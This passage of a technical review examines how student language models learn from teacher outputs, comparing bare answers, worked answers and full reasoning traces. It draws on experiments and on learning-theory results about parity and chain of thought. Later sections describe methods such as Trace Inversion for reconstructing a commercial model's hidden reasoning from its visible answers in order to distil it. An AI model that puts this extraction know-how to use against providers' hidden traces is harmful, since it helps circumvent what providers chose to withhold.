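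The last row of the table bears most directly on hidden reasoning. The students learned only from what Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its visible response. Lù and Reddy found that a larger thinking budget didn't make this visible reasoning any longer, and they suspect that the model did more of its thinking internally and wrote down a more condensed account. The student trained on that account scored lower than it had before training. Without the reduced budget, Gemini 3 Pro still supplied almost as many training steps, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. Lù and Reddy's explanation is plausible but untested, and it rests on one student. But the student that reached 41.5% had also learned from visible text alone, and it improved on an unfamiliar business platform as well, from 33.3% to 51.5%.

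### Ordinary answers and full traces

Someone who already has worked answers from a commercial model may want to know what the reasoning traces would add. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Scale or Reason?*. Their teacher was Qwen3-235B, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. For each of 1.3 million general prompts, they collected an ordinary answer with the mode off, and a trace and an answer with it on. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on either the ordinary answers or the traces with their answers. Three judge models compared the students' final answers with the reference answers and ignored the reasoning.

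| Student size | Open-ended mathematics: ordinary answers | With traces | General multiple choice: ordinary answers | With traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

In mathematics, traces added about 21 points for the two largest students. They added less on general multiple-choice questions and made the smallest student worse. With a narrower training set of 300,000 mathematics prompts, students of every size did worse on open-ended general questions when trained on traces than when trained on ordinary answers. The difference was 1.6 points for the largest student and 23.6 for the smallest.

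The two sets of targets probably differed in the quality of their answers as well as in format, though Boizard and colleagues treat format as the only difference. With its reasoning mode off, the teacher answered without thinking first, whereas a customer of a model with a hidden trace gets answers written after thinking. The 21-point gap may therefore overstate what that customer loses. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* used a model with a hidden trace, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, and found smaller gaps. Students given reconstructed reasoning for the model's answers beat students given only its final responses by 8.93 points on GSM8K and 6.40 on MATH-500.

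Students trained on traces also use more computation per answer. This computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. On open-ended tasks, students trained on traces wrote about seven times as much as those trained on ordinary answers. A student with 1.5 billion parameters trained on traces therefore uses about 1.5 times as much computation per answer (1.5 × 7 / 7) as one with 7 billion trained on ordinary answers. In open-ended mathematics, the smaller student scored 43.7 and the larger one scored 45.0.

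When Boizard and colleagues compared students at equal computation, those trained on ordinary answers were among the best in most cases. Training on reasoning traces was competitive mainly on open-ended tasks, for students with at least 7 billion parameters. This comparison helps a developer decide how to use a fixed amount of computation, but it is less useful for measuring what each student learned from the teacher, because the students differed in size and the larger one brought more ability from its original training.

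### Less learning or less computation?

Students trained on bare answers also write far less at test time, as the token counts in *MathShikkha* showed. They may therefore have scored lower on the textbook problems because they learned less, because they used fewer tokens to work out each answer, or both.

Let A(t, m) be the accuracy of a student trained on target t and tested in mode m, which is either writing out steps or answering directly. The gap that most studies report has two parts:

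A(worked, steps) − A(bare, direct) = [A(worked, steps) − A(bare, steps)] + [A(bare, steps) − A(bare, direct)]

The first bracket compares the two students when both can write out their steps. The second measures how much the bare-answer student loses by answering immediately. If the second bracket makes up most of the gap, the bare-answer student still has the skill as a latent ability, and a prompt or a little retraining might bring it back. Measuring the brackets separately takes one extra test, in which the bare-answer student has to write out its steps. The main results on Bangla problems, stripped answers and web agents don't include that test.

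*MathShikkha* contains some clues. It also tested students that had not been trained on the teacher's outputs, asking them for direct answers to problems from the same collection. This allows a comparison between trained and untrained students when neither group writes out its reasoning.

| Student | Untouched, answering directly | After bare-answer training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.8% | 49.5% |
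| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 6.2% | 47.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 11.3% | 48.8% |
| GanitLLM-4B | 18.6% | 29.6% |

By this measure, bare-answer training helped every student, three of them by a large margin. Part of the gain must come from learning the expected language and format, but the students clearly also got better at producing answers without visible steps. On the textbook problems, the students scored up to 69% before this training, when they could reason at length. Some of the apparent damage from bare-answer training therefore comes from students no longer having space to work through the problem before answering.

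The results by problem length suggest the same thing. The Qwen student trained on bare answers got 56.6% of one-step textbook problems right, but only 25.7% of three-step ones. The copy trained on worked answers fell only from 72.4% to 62.4%, and the original student's accuracy hardly changed. This pattern would appear if the student trained on bare answers had to do all its calculation before its first token. It would also appear if that student had learned less about long problems, which learning theory gives reasons to expect from training on bare answers.

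A few studies do let students reason again. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, trained a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters on about 809,000 responses after removing all the reasoning. If a response had an answer in a marked box, they kept only that answer, so some targets were just answers and others still showed working. Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off, and they tested the student both ways on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions.

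The experiment mainly tested how many of the teacher's token probabilities a student needs. Keeping only the top 15 at each position changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either mode, while switching thinking on or off changed it much more. A single score for an answer-only student therefore depends heavily on whether thinking is on during the test. Ghita and Desai caution that this wasn't a controlled test of removing traces, because their students with traces learned from a different set of prompts. The students trained with traces also scored below the untouched model on MMLU-Pro, so a lower score after answer-only training wouldn't by itself show that the missing reasoning caused it.

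Another approach is to train the student without directly training its reasoning. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, trained two Qwen3.5 students on 1,000 tasks that required a series of tool calls, such as finding a company and then retrieving its accounts. The training text included reconstructed reasoning, which other models wrote after the tool calls had succeeded. One version of each student learned to write the reasoning, the tool calls and the final answer. For the other version, the loss covered only the tool calls and the final answer, which together show the method much as a program does. All the students could reason at test time.

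| Loss covers | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untouched student, thinking) | 41.0% | 53.5% |
| Tool calls and final answer | 59.5% | 86.0% |
| Reasoning, tool calls and final answer | 35.0% | 17.5% |

The percentages show how often a student gave any final answer to the 200 test tasks, right or wrong. The larger student trained to write the reconstructed reasoning made 6.7 tool calls per task, compared with 4.0 for the version trained without it. Each test ended after eight turns, so the student trained with the reasoning may often have run out of turns. Correctness improved much less than completion, and no student reproduced even 10% of the figures in the reference answers.

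Even so, the students that did best were trained to produce the teacher's actions and answers but kept their own way of thinking. They still read the reconstructed reasoning during training, so they didn't learn entirely without it. But the experiment shows that training on a teacher's actions and answers doesn't have to stop a student from reasoning, as long as the targets don't train it to answer immediately.

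A further experiment by Boizard and colleagues provides evidence that traces teach students more than how to write longer answers. They mixed the two kinds of target in the training data. Students with 25 to 50% traces in their data did much better at mathematics than students trained only on ordinary answers, yet still wrote short answers, so extra computation at test time can't explain the gain. It came either from the traces or from the better answers that probably accompanied them.

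### Tasks where the answer is enough

*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* comes closest to measuring both brackets, because it tests every student with thinking on and off. It trains Qwen3 students on teachers' summaries of 1,000 Canadian court opinions. The score is the share of expert-marked arguments that a summary covers, as judged by a language model. The table gives each student's score in its better mode.

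| Student size | Untouched | GPT-5-mini's summaries | Qwen3-14B's summaries | Qwen3-14B's traces and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.514 | 0.554 | 0.628 | 0.632 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.530 | 0.658 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| 4 billion | 0.635 | 0.714 | 0.744 | 0.753 |
| 8 billion | 0.658 | 0.741 | 0.784 | 0.785 |

On this task, the student learned about as much without the teacher's trace. Adding the trace changed its score by about 0.01 at most, whether thinking was on or off. A student trained on summaries alone also performed about as well without thinking, with a difference of no more than 0.007.

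GPT-5-mini hides its reasoning trace, so its students had only its outputs to learn from, as when someone distils a commercial model. The largest of these students scored 0.741, compared with 0.742 for GPT-5-mini. The largest student of Qwen3-14B beat its teacher's score of 0.738. Summaries by legal experts were less useful as training text and left the largest student well below its score before training.

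After training on GPT-5-mini's summaries, the smallest student omitted far fewer of the arguments but contradicted more of them, about 14% compared with 10 to 11% before. It mentioned more arguments, so it had more chances to get one wrong. The largest student contradicted slightly fewer after training, about 11% compared with 12% before.

Most of the improvement in coverage appeared after training on only ten summaries. Ten examples can hardly teach a model to understand court opinions, so the students probably knew how to find the arguments already and learned which ones to include in a summary. The finished summary shows which arguments the teacher chose, so a reasoning trace adds little.

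## What learning theory says about learning from answers alone

In the matched comparisons, students trained on answers alone did much worse at mathematics than those also trained on the teacher's reasoning trace, but leaving out the trace made little difference when students learned to summarise court opinions. Learning theory helps explain this contrast because it separates three obstacles that a test score does not distinguish. The answers may contain too little information to identify the teacher's rule. They may contain enough, but finding the rule may take more computation than training provides. Or the student may learn the rule but be unable to carry it out when it has to answer at once.

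### Ten hidden positions among thirty

Suppose a teacher reads a string of 30 bits and answers with the parity of ten particular positions, which is 1 if an odd number of them hold a 1 and 0 otherwise. The student sees the strings and answers but is not told which positions count. There are 30,045,015 ways to choose ten positions from 30.

Any two of these candidate rules disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones. Since 2²⁵ is about 33.6 million, about 25 examples contain enough information to identify the right rule. With 32 examples, the chance that any wrong rule still fits is below 1%. The evidence accumulates because these positions stay the same across examples, whereas the prize in the earlier box game could move each time.

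Finding the rule can also be easy. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position counts and 0 if it doesn't, and so on. Each example is then an equation,

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₃₀x₃₀ = y (mod 2)

and slightly more than 30 random examples are usually enough to solve for all the unknowns by Gaussian elimination, the method taught at school for simultaneous equations. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that the work grows only as the cube of the string's length. The method does need every answer to be right, which a real teacher can't guarantee.

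Developers don't train language models by elimination. They use gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss. Write the answers as +1 and −1, let h be the correct rule, f the student's output and w one of its weights, and take half the squared error as the loss. The slope of the loss is

E[f · ∂f/∂w] − E[h · ∂f/∂w]

where E is the average over all strings. Only the second term depends on the hidden rule. It measures how well the rule correlates with the effect of w on the output. The candidate rules are all uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of their correlations with any one function have a limited sum, and the average over the candidates satisfies

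average of E[h · ∂f/∂w]² ≤ E[(∂f/∂w)²] / 30,045,015

Taking square roots shows that the part of the slope that depends on the rule is typically at most 1/5,481 of the size of ∂f/∂w. Estimating such a correlation from n examples gives a random error of about 1/√n, so with 10,000 examples the error is around 55 times the signal. Gradient descent would need about 30 million examples to detect the rule that elimination finds with a few dozen.

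The student can still lower its training loss by memorising the strings it has seen. It can then only guess on new strings, as models did in the fact-learning experiments, although here the data did contain the rule.

### Adding the steps

Now suppose the teacher writes out running parities: the first hidden bit, then the parity of the first two, and so on up to ten. The running value changes only when the bit just added is a 1, so for each step the student only has to find which of the 30 positions holds a 1 exactly when the value changes. The table also includes a teacher that shows one intermediate result, the parity of five of the ten positions.

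| What the teacher shows | Possibilities to search | Examples for a 99% chance that only the right rule fits | Limit on the gradient signal at the hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30,045,015 | 32 | 1/5,481 |
| One intermediate parity, then the answer | 142,506, then 53,130 | 25 | 1/377 |
| All running parities | 30 at each of ten steps | 15 | 1/5.5 |

Seeing the steps roughly halves the number of examples a student needs, but it cuts the search from 30 million possibilities to about 300. In this problem, the size of the search limits a student that sees only answers much more than a lack of information does.

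Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved the first positive theorem of this kind. They studied a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time, learning the parity of a hidden half of the bits in a string. If the training text includes the parities of pairs of hidden bits, then of groups of four, and so on, the number of gradient updates the network needs grows only polynomially with the length of the string. Without those steps, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates. The proof accounts for the network relying on its own earlier steps, which lets mistakes build up, but only slowly. If each of 200 steps goes wrong on one string in 10,000, the final answer is wrong on at most 2% of strings.

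They also trained transformers the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. A model trained with the steps easily learned the parity of 16 hidden positions among 32, but without them it learned nothing in more than two million updates.

Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, which learns the task in a single update when given the intermediate parities and somewhat more than d² strings of d bits. This speed depends on a favourable design in which the last part of the network already computes the parity of two bits, so training only has to find which positions to combine. In experiments with 32 hidden positions among 64 and 100,000 strings, the model trained on answers alone settled at the loss it would get by always outputting zero, midway between the two possible answers. The model given the correct steps solved the problem.

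Another version also trained on the correct steps, but had to compute each step from its own earlier outputs. Its steps improved but its final answers didn't, because a parity computed from even one unreliable value is no better than a guess. It succeeded when the researchers blocked the later steps until the earlier ones worked.

The negative results have limits too. Kim and Suzuki's theorem allows a small worst-case error in every gradient and assumes that training averages over separate examples. Wies and colleagues point out that training on a few examples at a time can learn parities efficiently if the network starts from a specially constructed state. Gradient training can therefore learn parity in principle, but ordinary training from an ordinary start tends to fail.

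Wies and colleagues extend their theorem to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A circuit of simple logic gates can calculate such a function, and a student that sees every gate's output can learn it one gate at a time. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from answers alone, and any fast learner does little better than guess. The encrypted message mentioned earlier is a similar case.

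### Does a longer trace make answers less informative?

Parity has a fixed number of candidate rules. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, set up a more general model that resembles a language model. A single rule adds one token at a time to the text for T steps, and the last token is the answer. One learner is trained on all T tokens and another on only the last, but both are tested on just the answer.

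If F is a finite set of candidate rules, then

(2/ε) (ln |F| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough for an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, whichever learner we consider and however large T is. A rule with a short description doesn't become harder to identify just because it runs for a long time.

This changes when the set of rules is infinite, as it is when a rule has adjustable weights. Researchers then often measure the size of the set by its VC dimension D, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The learner that sees only answers may need a number of examples proportional to D × T, and Joshi and colleagues construct cases where it does. In such a case with D = 10 and T = 1,000, for any learner that sees fewer than 5,000 answers, the set contains a rule on which the learner has at least an 80% chance of being wrong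 at least a quarter of the time. For the learner that sees every token, they prove that a number proportional to D × log T is enough, leaving aside factors that depend on the accuracy required.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) have since removed the log T in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. The number of examples a student needs needn't grow with T, the length of the chain, if the student sees every token. When it sees only the answers, the number can grow at almost any rate from zero to proportional to T, depending on the set of rules. They also proved that no single measure of a set of rules can predict in general when the growth will be slower than proportional. The length of a teacher's hidden trace is therefore a poor guide to how much a student loses by not seeing it.

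Both papers score only the final answer, so a student that reaches it through a different chain of thought still gets full credit. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) studies a stricter goal that is closer to a test of imitation than of capability, because a student fails if a single token of its chain differs from the teacher's.

Joshi and colleagues also found a case where seeing the chain greatly reduces the computation needed to learn. Their rule looks at the last d bits, multiplies each by a weight, and writes 1 if the total passes a threshold. If the student sees the chain, each bit gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming, a standard method for such problems, finds suitable weights quickly. If the student sees only the answers, no efficient method exists, provided that certain standard problems in cryptography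 are as hard as experts believe. Joshi and colleagues don't know whether the chain also reduces the number of examples needed.

### How much information the trace adds

In *MathShikkha* and similar comparisons, worked answers helped some students and not others. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, offer a way to measure what a trace is worth for a given problem. They look at every rule h that gives wrong answers on more than a share ε of questions, and ask how often it would still match both the teacher's trace and its answer. The information in the trace is

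I(ε) = the smallest value of −ln P(h matches the trace and the answer) over all such rules

If this is large, every bad rule soon gives itself away. For a finite set of rules H, the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most ε is

(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

The usual guarantee for learning from answers alone has ε in place of I(ε), so I(ε)/ε measures how many answers it takes to match one trace.

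The simulations used finite-state machines, which read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few internal states, and accept or reject the string at the end. The answer alone gives one bit, while a trace lists every state the machine passed through. For strings of ten symbols, the measure predicted that a learner with traces would need about 600 times fewer examples to make no errors, and in the simulations it needed between 100 and 1,000 times fewer. For a version of the threshold rule with eight weights and 16 steps, the predicted reduction was about sixfold and the simulated reduction about fivefold.

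A learner given only the first part of each machine's trace got most of the benefit. This is encouraging for students that are given some of a teacher's steps, though the first few states of a small machine aren't much like a provider's reasoning summary.

For the parity problem, the measure is ln 2 with or without the running parities, because a wrong rule that differs from the right one only at the last hidden position still matches the whole chain on half of all strings. Yet the running parities make the rule far easier to find. A student can therefore benefit greatly from steps that contain little new information.

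Training on traces can also make a student worse. Altabaa and colleagues assume at first that the student can reproduce the teacher's trace exactly. A student that can match the answers but not the trace may learn nothing useful from the trace, in which case discarding it would be better. A small student learning from a large teacher might be in this position, which may be one reason traces made the smallest students worse in some of the matched comparisons.

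### What a transformer can do in one pass

Even if the student has found the right rule, it must still carry out that rule. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. A longer input gives it more positions to process in parallel but no more layers, so the number of operations it can do one after another stays the same. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for another pass through all the layers, so writing a thousand tokens gives it a thousand passes in sequence.

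In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps for inputs of length n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what circuits of fixed depth can compute, even if their gates can count |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
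| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits assume widely believed but unproved conjectures about computational complexity, and numerical precision that grows only slowly with text length. The positive results assume a slightly modified transformer with idealised attention. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

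Tracking the orientation of a 20-sided die illustrates this limit. The die has 60 possible orientations, and the task is to work out which one it ends in after many turns. The order of the turns matters, and there is no known way for a shallow circuit to combine them all. Parity doesn't illustrate the limit, because circuits that can count can work out whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd, so one pass is enough in principle.

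In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the mathematical form of this puzzle. Models that wrote down the orientation after each turn were right every time, for up to 128 turns. With filler in place of those steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as random guessing (1.7%). Models without written steps did well only on short sequences, even though they received the correct orientation after every turn during training. Two-layer models could track about 8 turns, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Better training data can't remove this limit for long sequences, and neither can methods that teach a model to do its written steps internally, such as those tried on multiplication.

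Models trained to write down only every second orientation, or fewer, all stayed at chance. Skipping steps probably made the rule too hard to find, as it does in parity. The depth limit alone doesn't explain the failure, because one pass can easily combine two turns.

Limited depth doesn't explain every failure to answer without reasoning. Two layers are enough for sequences of four turns in a model trained on the puzzle. Yet Qwen3-32B, an open model with far more layers, scored no more than 3% on sequences of that length when it had to answer without its reasoning, compared with 62% when it could reason. Without reasoning, it did equally badly on easier versions where the depth limit doesn't apply. Qwen probably lacked practice, or struggled to apply the rules, which it had to read from the prompt.

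The same researchers replaced the reasoning of four open models with filler on the competition problems of MATH-500 and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33%. The experiment did not test how far training on bare answers could raise that accuracy. In *MathShikkha*, such training raised direct accuracy a great deal.

The one-pass depth limit applies to what a student writes at test time, not to what it saw in training. A student that learned from answers isn't subject to the limit if it still reasons before it replies, but it must have learned, or already know, which steps to write.

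### Where real students differ

The theorems mostly concern the hardest rule in a set, and the networks in the parity experiments started with no useful knowledge, so they initially favored no set of ten positions over any other. If the search had been limited to ten adjacent positions, only 21 candidates would have remained, and answers alone would have been enough to find the right one quickly. Pretraining narrows the search for real student models in many similar ways. For example, a model trained on thousands of algebra textbooks doesn't have to learn from an answer of 42 that adding and subtracting are worth trying.

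With parity, a student that has found nine of the ten positions is still right only half the time, so partial progress doesn't improve its accuracy. In most subjects, a partly correct method gets some questions right, and training can build on it. I expect bare answers to work better in those subjects than the parity results suggest, but the theorems don't establish how much better. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which tasks a practical network can learn from answers alone.

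The theorems also usually compare a student trained on every step with one trained on answers alone, but many real outputs include some of the steps. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate results could bring a similar advantage. In the parity table, one intermediate result makes the search about 150 times smaller, but the search would still grow exponentially with string length.

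None of these proofs requires the steps to come from the teacher's private reasoning. Running parities work equally well in a visible answer or a hidden trace, and the proofs don't use false starts. A worked answer that shows every intermediate result therefore gives the student what the positive theorems require. The exception is a line that the student can't derive from the lines before it, such as the choice of 13 in the earlier example. The student has to learn from such a line as it would from a bare answer.

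## Adding reconstructed reasoning and reinforcement learning to the teacher's outputs

If a student can learn from reasoning steps that aren't the teacher's own, another model could write them. Suppose a developer has a question x and a teacher's visible answer a, and a second model, the reconstructor, writes reasoning s that leads from x to a. If a student learns much more from s and a together than from a alone, the teacher's outputs may already have contained enough information, but in a form the student couldn't use.

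The complication is that the reconstructor has knowledge of its own. It never sees the teacher's hidden trace r, so

P(s | x, a, r) = P(s | x, a)

and anything in s that reflects how the teacher reasoned was already present in x and a. Everything else comes from the reconstructor, which may have learned from a strong reasoning model. Separating the two contributions takes an extra student, trained directly on that model's reasoning with no teacher involved.

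### Rebuilding the steps from the answer

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested this with a method called Trace Inversion. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 questions, with answers and traces from an open reasoning model, to write the trace from the question and answer. Then they ran it on a teacher's answers to 10,000 other questions and trained students on the reconstructed traces. Their first teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which shows its traces, so they could also train students on the real ones.

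The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 and on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. "Weak" means the reconstructor learned from the traces of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) instead of R1's.

| Text the student learned from | MATH500: Qwen 7B | MATH500: Llama 8B | JEEBench: Qwen 7B | JEEBench: Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
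| None (untouched student) | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| R1's visible answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| Steps rebuilt from answers, weak | 66.4 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 16.3 |
| Steps rebuilt from answers and summaries, weak | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 |
| Steps rebuilt from answers, R1-trained | 74.1 | 62.0 | 33.2 | 25.2 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

The visible answers in these experiments include the working. For example, one problem in the paper gives the vectors a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2) and asks for the k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b. The teacher's visible answer works out both vectors, sets their components in proportion and solves to get k = −1/3. The rebuilt trace takes far longer to reach this value. It starts by considering what "same or opposite direction" means and looks for other solutions after finding k, but it adds very little mathematics to the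 visible answer.

Even so, Qwen's score on MATH500 fell by 10 points when it learned from the answers, but not when it learned from the rebuilt traces. With 500 problems, a score near 72% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the fall is real, but the differences between 71.2%, 72.2% and 74.1% are too small to interpret. Learning from R1's own traces didn't clearly improve Qwen's score either. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's makers had already optimised it for MATH500.

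Llama is a better test case. It gained 2 points from R1's answers, 20 from steps rebuilt from those answers, and 18 from R1's real traces. On JEEBench, the rebuilt steps gave Qwen about a third of the benefit that R1's traces did. But on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Llama's score fell from 13.1% to 8.6% with rebuilt steps and to 9.8% with R1's traces, perhaps because the reasoning's mathematical style didn't suit programming.

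These results come from the reconstructor trained on thousands of R1's own traces, which someone working with a closed teacher would not have. With the weak reconstructor and only the answers, Qwen scored 66.4% on MATH500, below its score before training, and the other three results were within 3 points of the students' scores before training. Adding summaries helped considerably more, but Qwen2.5-7B had written them from R1's actual traces, so they contained some of the hidden reasoning.

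The reasoning's form clearly mattered, at least for Llama, but it had to be the right form. When the researchers asked an untrained Qwen to supply the missing reasoning, it wrote about 1,000 tokens per problem, while R1's real traces averaged 6,131 and the weak reconstructor's averaged 5,434.

### How much came from the teacher?

Zhang and colleagues also used a teacher whose reasoning traces are hidden, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. This time the table includes students that learned directly from the models behind the reconstructors, without using GPT-5.4 mini.

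| Text the student learned from | MATH500: Qwen 7B | MATH500: Llama 8B | JEEBench: Qwen 7B | JEEBench: Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched student) | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Steps rebuilt from answers and summaries, weak | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
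| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |
| Steps rebuilt from answers, R1-trained | 71.8 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 16.6 |
| Steps rebuilt from answers and summaries, R1-trained | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |

The paper's introduction highlights that Llama's MATH500 score rose from 16.4% to 52.4% when rebuilt traces replaced summaries and answers in the training data. Most of that gain offsets the drop caused by training on summaries and answers, since the original Llama scored 42.1%. Training on 10,000 mostly correct solutions is unlikely to have destroyed a student's mathematical ability. The students whose scores collapsed had probably learned to write in a form that the tests couldn't score, or to stop too early, but the paper doesn't test either explanation.

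The more revealing comparison is with students trained on R1's own traces. When the R1-trained reconstructor had only GPT-5.4 mini's answers to work from, Qwen did slightly worse on the rebuilt traces than on R1's, and Llama did 12 and 7 points worse, so a developer would have done better to train on R1 directly. When the reconstructor also had summaries, the rebuilt traces gave better results in one of the four comparisons, equal results in one and worse results in two. R1 scores about as well as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests (91.6% against 91.4% on MATH500, 87.1% against 85.1% on JEEBench), so GPT-5.4 mini had little to offer that R1 lacked.

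The weak model scores only 32.6% on JEEBench, so its students had much more to gain from GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen scored 10 points higher on MATH500 and 12 points higher on JEEBench with traces rebuilt from the teacher's answers and summaries than with the weak model's own traces. Llama improved by 5.5 points on JEEBench and not at all on MATH500. This is the paper's best evidence that the teacher passed something useful to the student. However, the students gained between 0 and 6 points over their original scores, and those gains relied on summaries.

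Small differences in these tables deserve little weight because the paper gives two sets of scores for what appears to be the same Llama student, 52.4% and 19.9% in one place and 50.2% and 15.5% in another.

### Rebuilt steps that teach better than the originals

In several of these comparisons, students learned at least as much from rebuilt traces as from real ones. Zhang and colleagues think rebuilt traces are cleaner to learn from because a reconstructor that knows the answer can go straight to it, while a real trace contains dead ends. If they are right, some of the reasoning a provider hides is of no use to a student.

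*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) turns this idea into a training objective. A 7-billion-parameter model receives both the problem and the solution and only has to write an explanation. Its reward is higher when the explanation raises the probability the student assigns to the known solution, and when the student can follow each step. Because the explaining model never has to solve the problem, it can be much weaker than whatever produced the solution.

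A reconstructor that has seen the answer can also state the result early and then justify it, which a student can't do on a new problem. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* cites a 2026 finding by Lee and colleagues that telling a model to rationalise its way towards a given answer can make the resulting text worse for distillation. The paper tries to avoid this by training its reconstructor, Qwen3-4B, on pairs of traces that share a question and visible answer. In each pair, a model wrote one trace before giving the answer, and a model wrote the other afterwards as a substitute. The reconstructor learns to prefer the original trace.

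Its training pairs came from four families of open models, none of them MiMo. The table shows how a student with 1.5 billion parameters performed after training on about 5,000 examples, with the teacher's answers held fixed and only the reasoning varied.

| Teacher | GSM8K: Trace Inversion | Preference-trained | Teacher's own traces | MATH-500: Trace Inversion | Preference-trained | Teacher's own traces |
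|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.5 | 57.9 | 49.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 | 23.0 |
| Kimi | 38.1 | 53.3 | 56.9 | 16.4 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| GLM | 33.4 | 52.6 | 48.4 | 13.4 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| MiMo | – | 49.6 | 54.0 | – | 22.6 | 18.6 |

Before training on the teachers' outputs, the student scored 27.2% on GSM8K and 15.0% on MATH-500. Preference-trained reconstruction did about as well as the teachers' own traces on GSM8K and somewhat better on MATH-500, based on a single run for each student. Trace Inversion hardly helped with DeepSeek's answers. This suggests the earlier results may be fragile, although researchers who propose a new method have little reason to tune the method they compare it with.

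Part of the improvement comes from better-formatted answers. Before training, the student scored 3.5% on GPQA, where guessing gives about 25%, so it was mostly failing to give a usable answer. None of the trained students reached 25% either. The paper counts GPQA among the tests on which rebuilt traces beat real ones, but scores below chance are little evidence of scientific ability.

In the same paper, the researchers also tested whether a model's visible answer contains information about its hidden reasoning. The reconstructor produced one trace from one model's answer and another from a different model's answer to the same problem, and a judge model chose which was closer to the first model's real trace. The researchers kept only pairs of answers with the same final result. The judge chose the matching reconstruction in 57% to 65% of comparisons (61% for MiMo), counting ties as half, compared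 with the 50% expected by chance. The answers therefore contain some information about the hidden traces, but it could be largely stylistic, because the judge was told to consider phrasing and notation as well as strategy.

In *TraceForge*'s coding experiments, the reconstructor learned to write like the student's model family. The students were copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, each trained on 5,000 examples of coding agents' work.

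| Source of the reasoning | Source of the answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| Reconstructed in Qwen's style | Fable 5 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0% | 24.6% |
| Trace Inversion | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Reconstructed in Qwen's style | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.2% | 60.1% |

The first two rows use the same questions and answers. On HumanEval+, the student trained on reconstructed reasoning scored 3.7 points higher than the one trained on Fable 5's reasoning, a difference of six tasks. This is weak evidence, because the latter student's score fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and climbed back to 64.6% within a single run. The lead on MBPP+, another set of short programming tasks, held at all five points where the student was tested. The sole author, who promotes a data service based on the method, suspects that students learn more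 easily from a familiar style.

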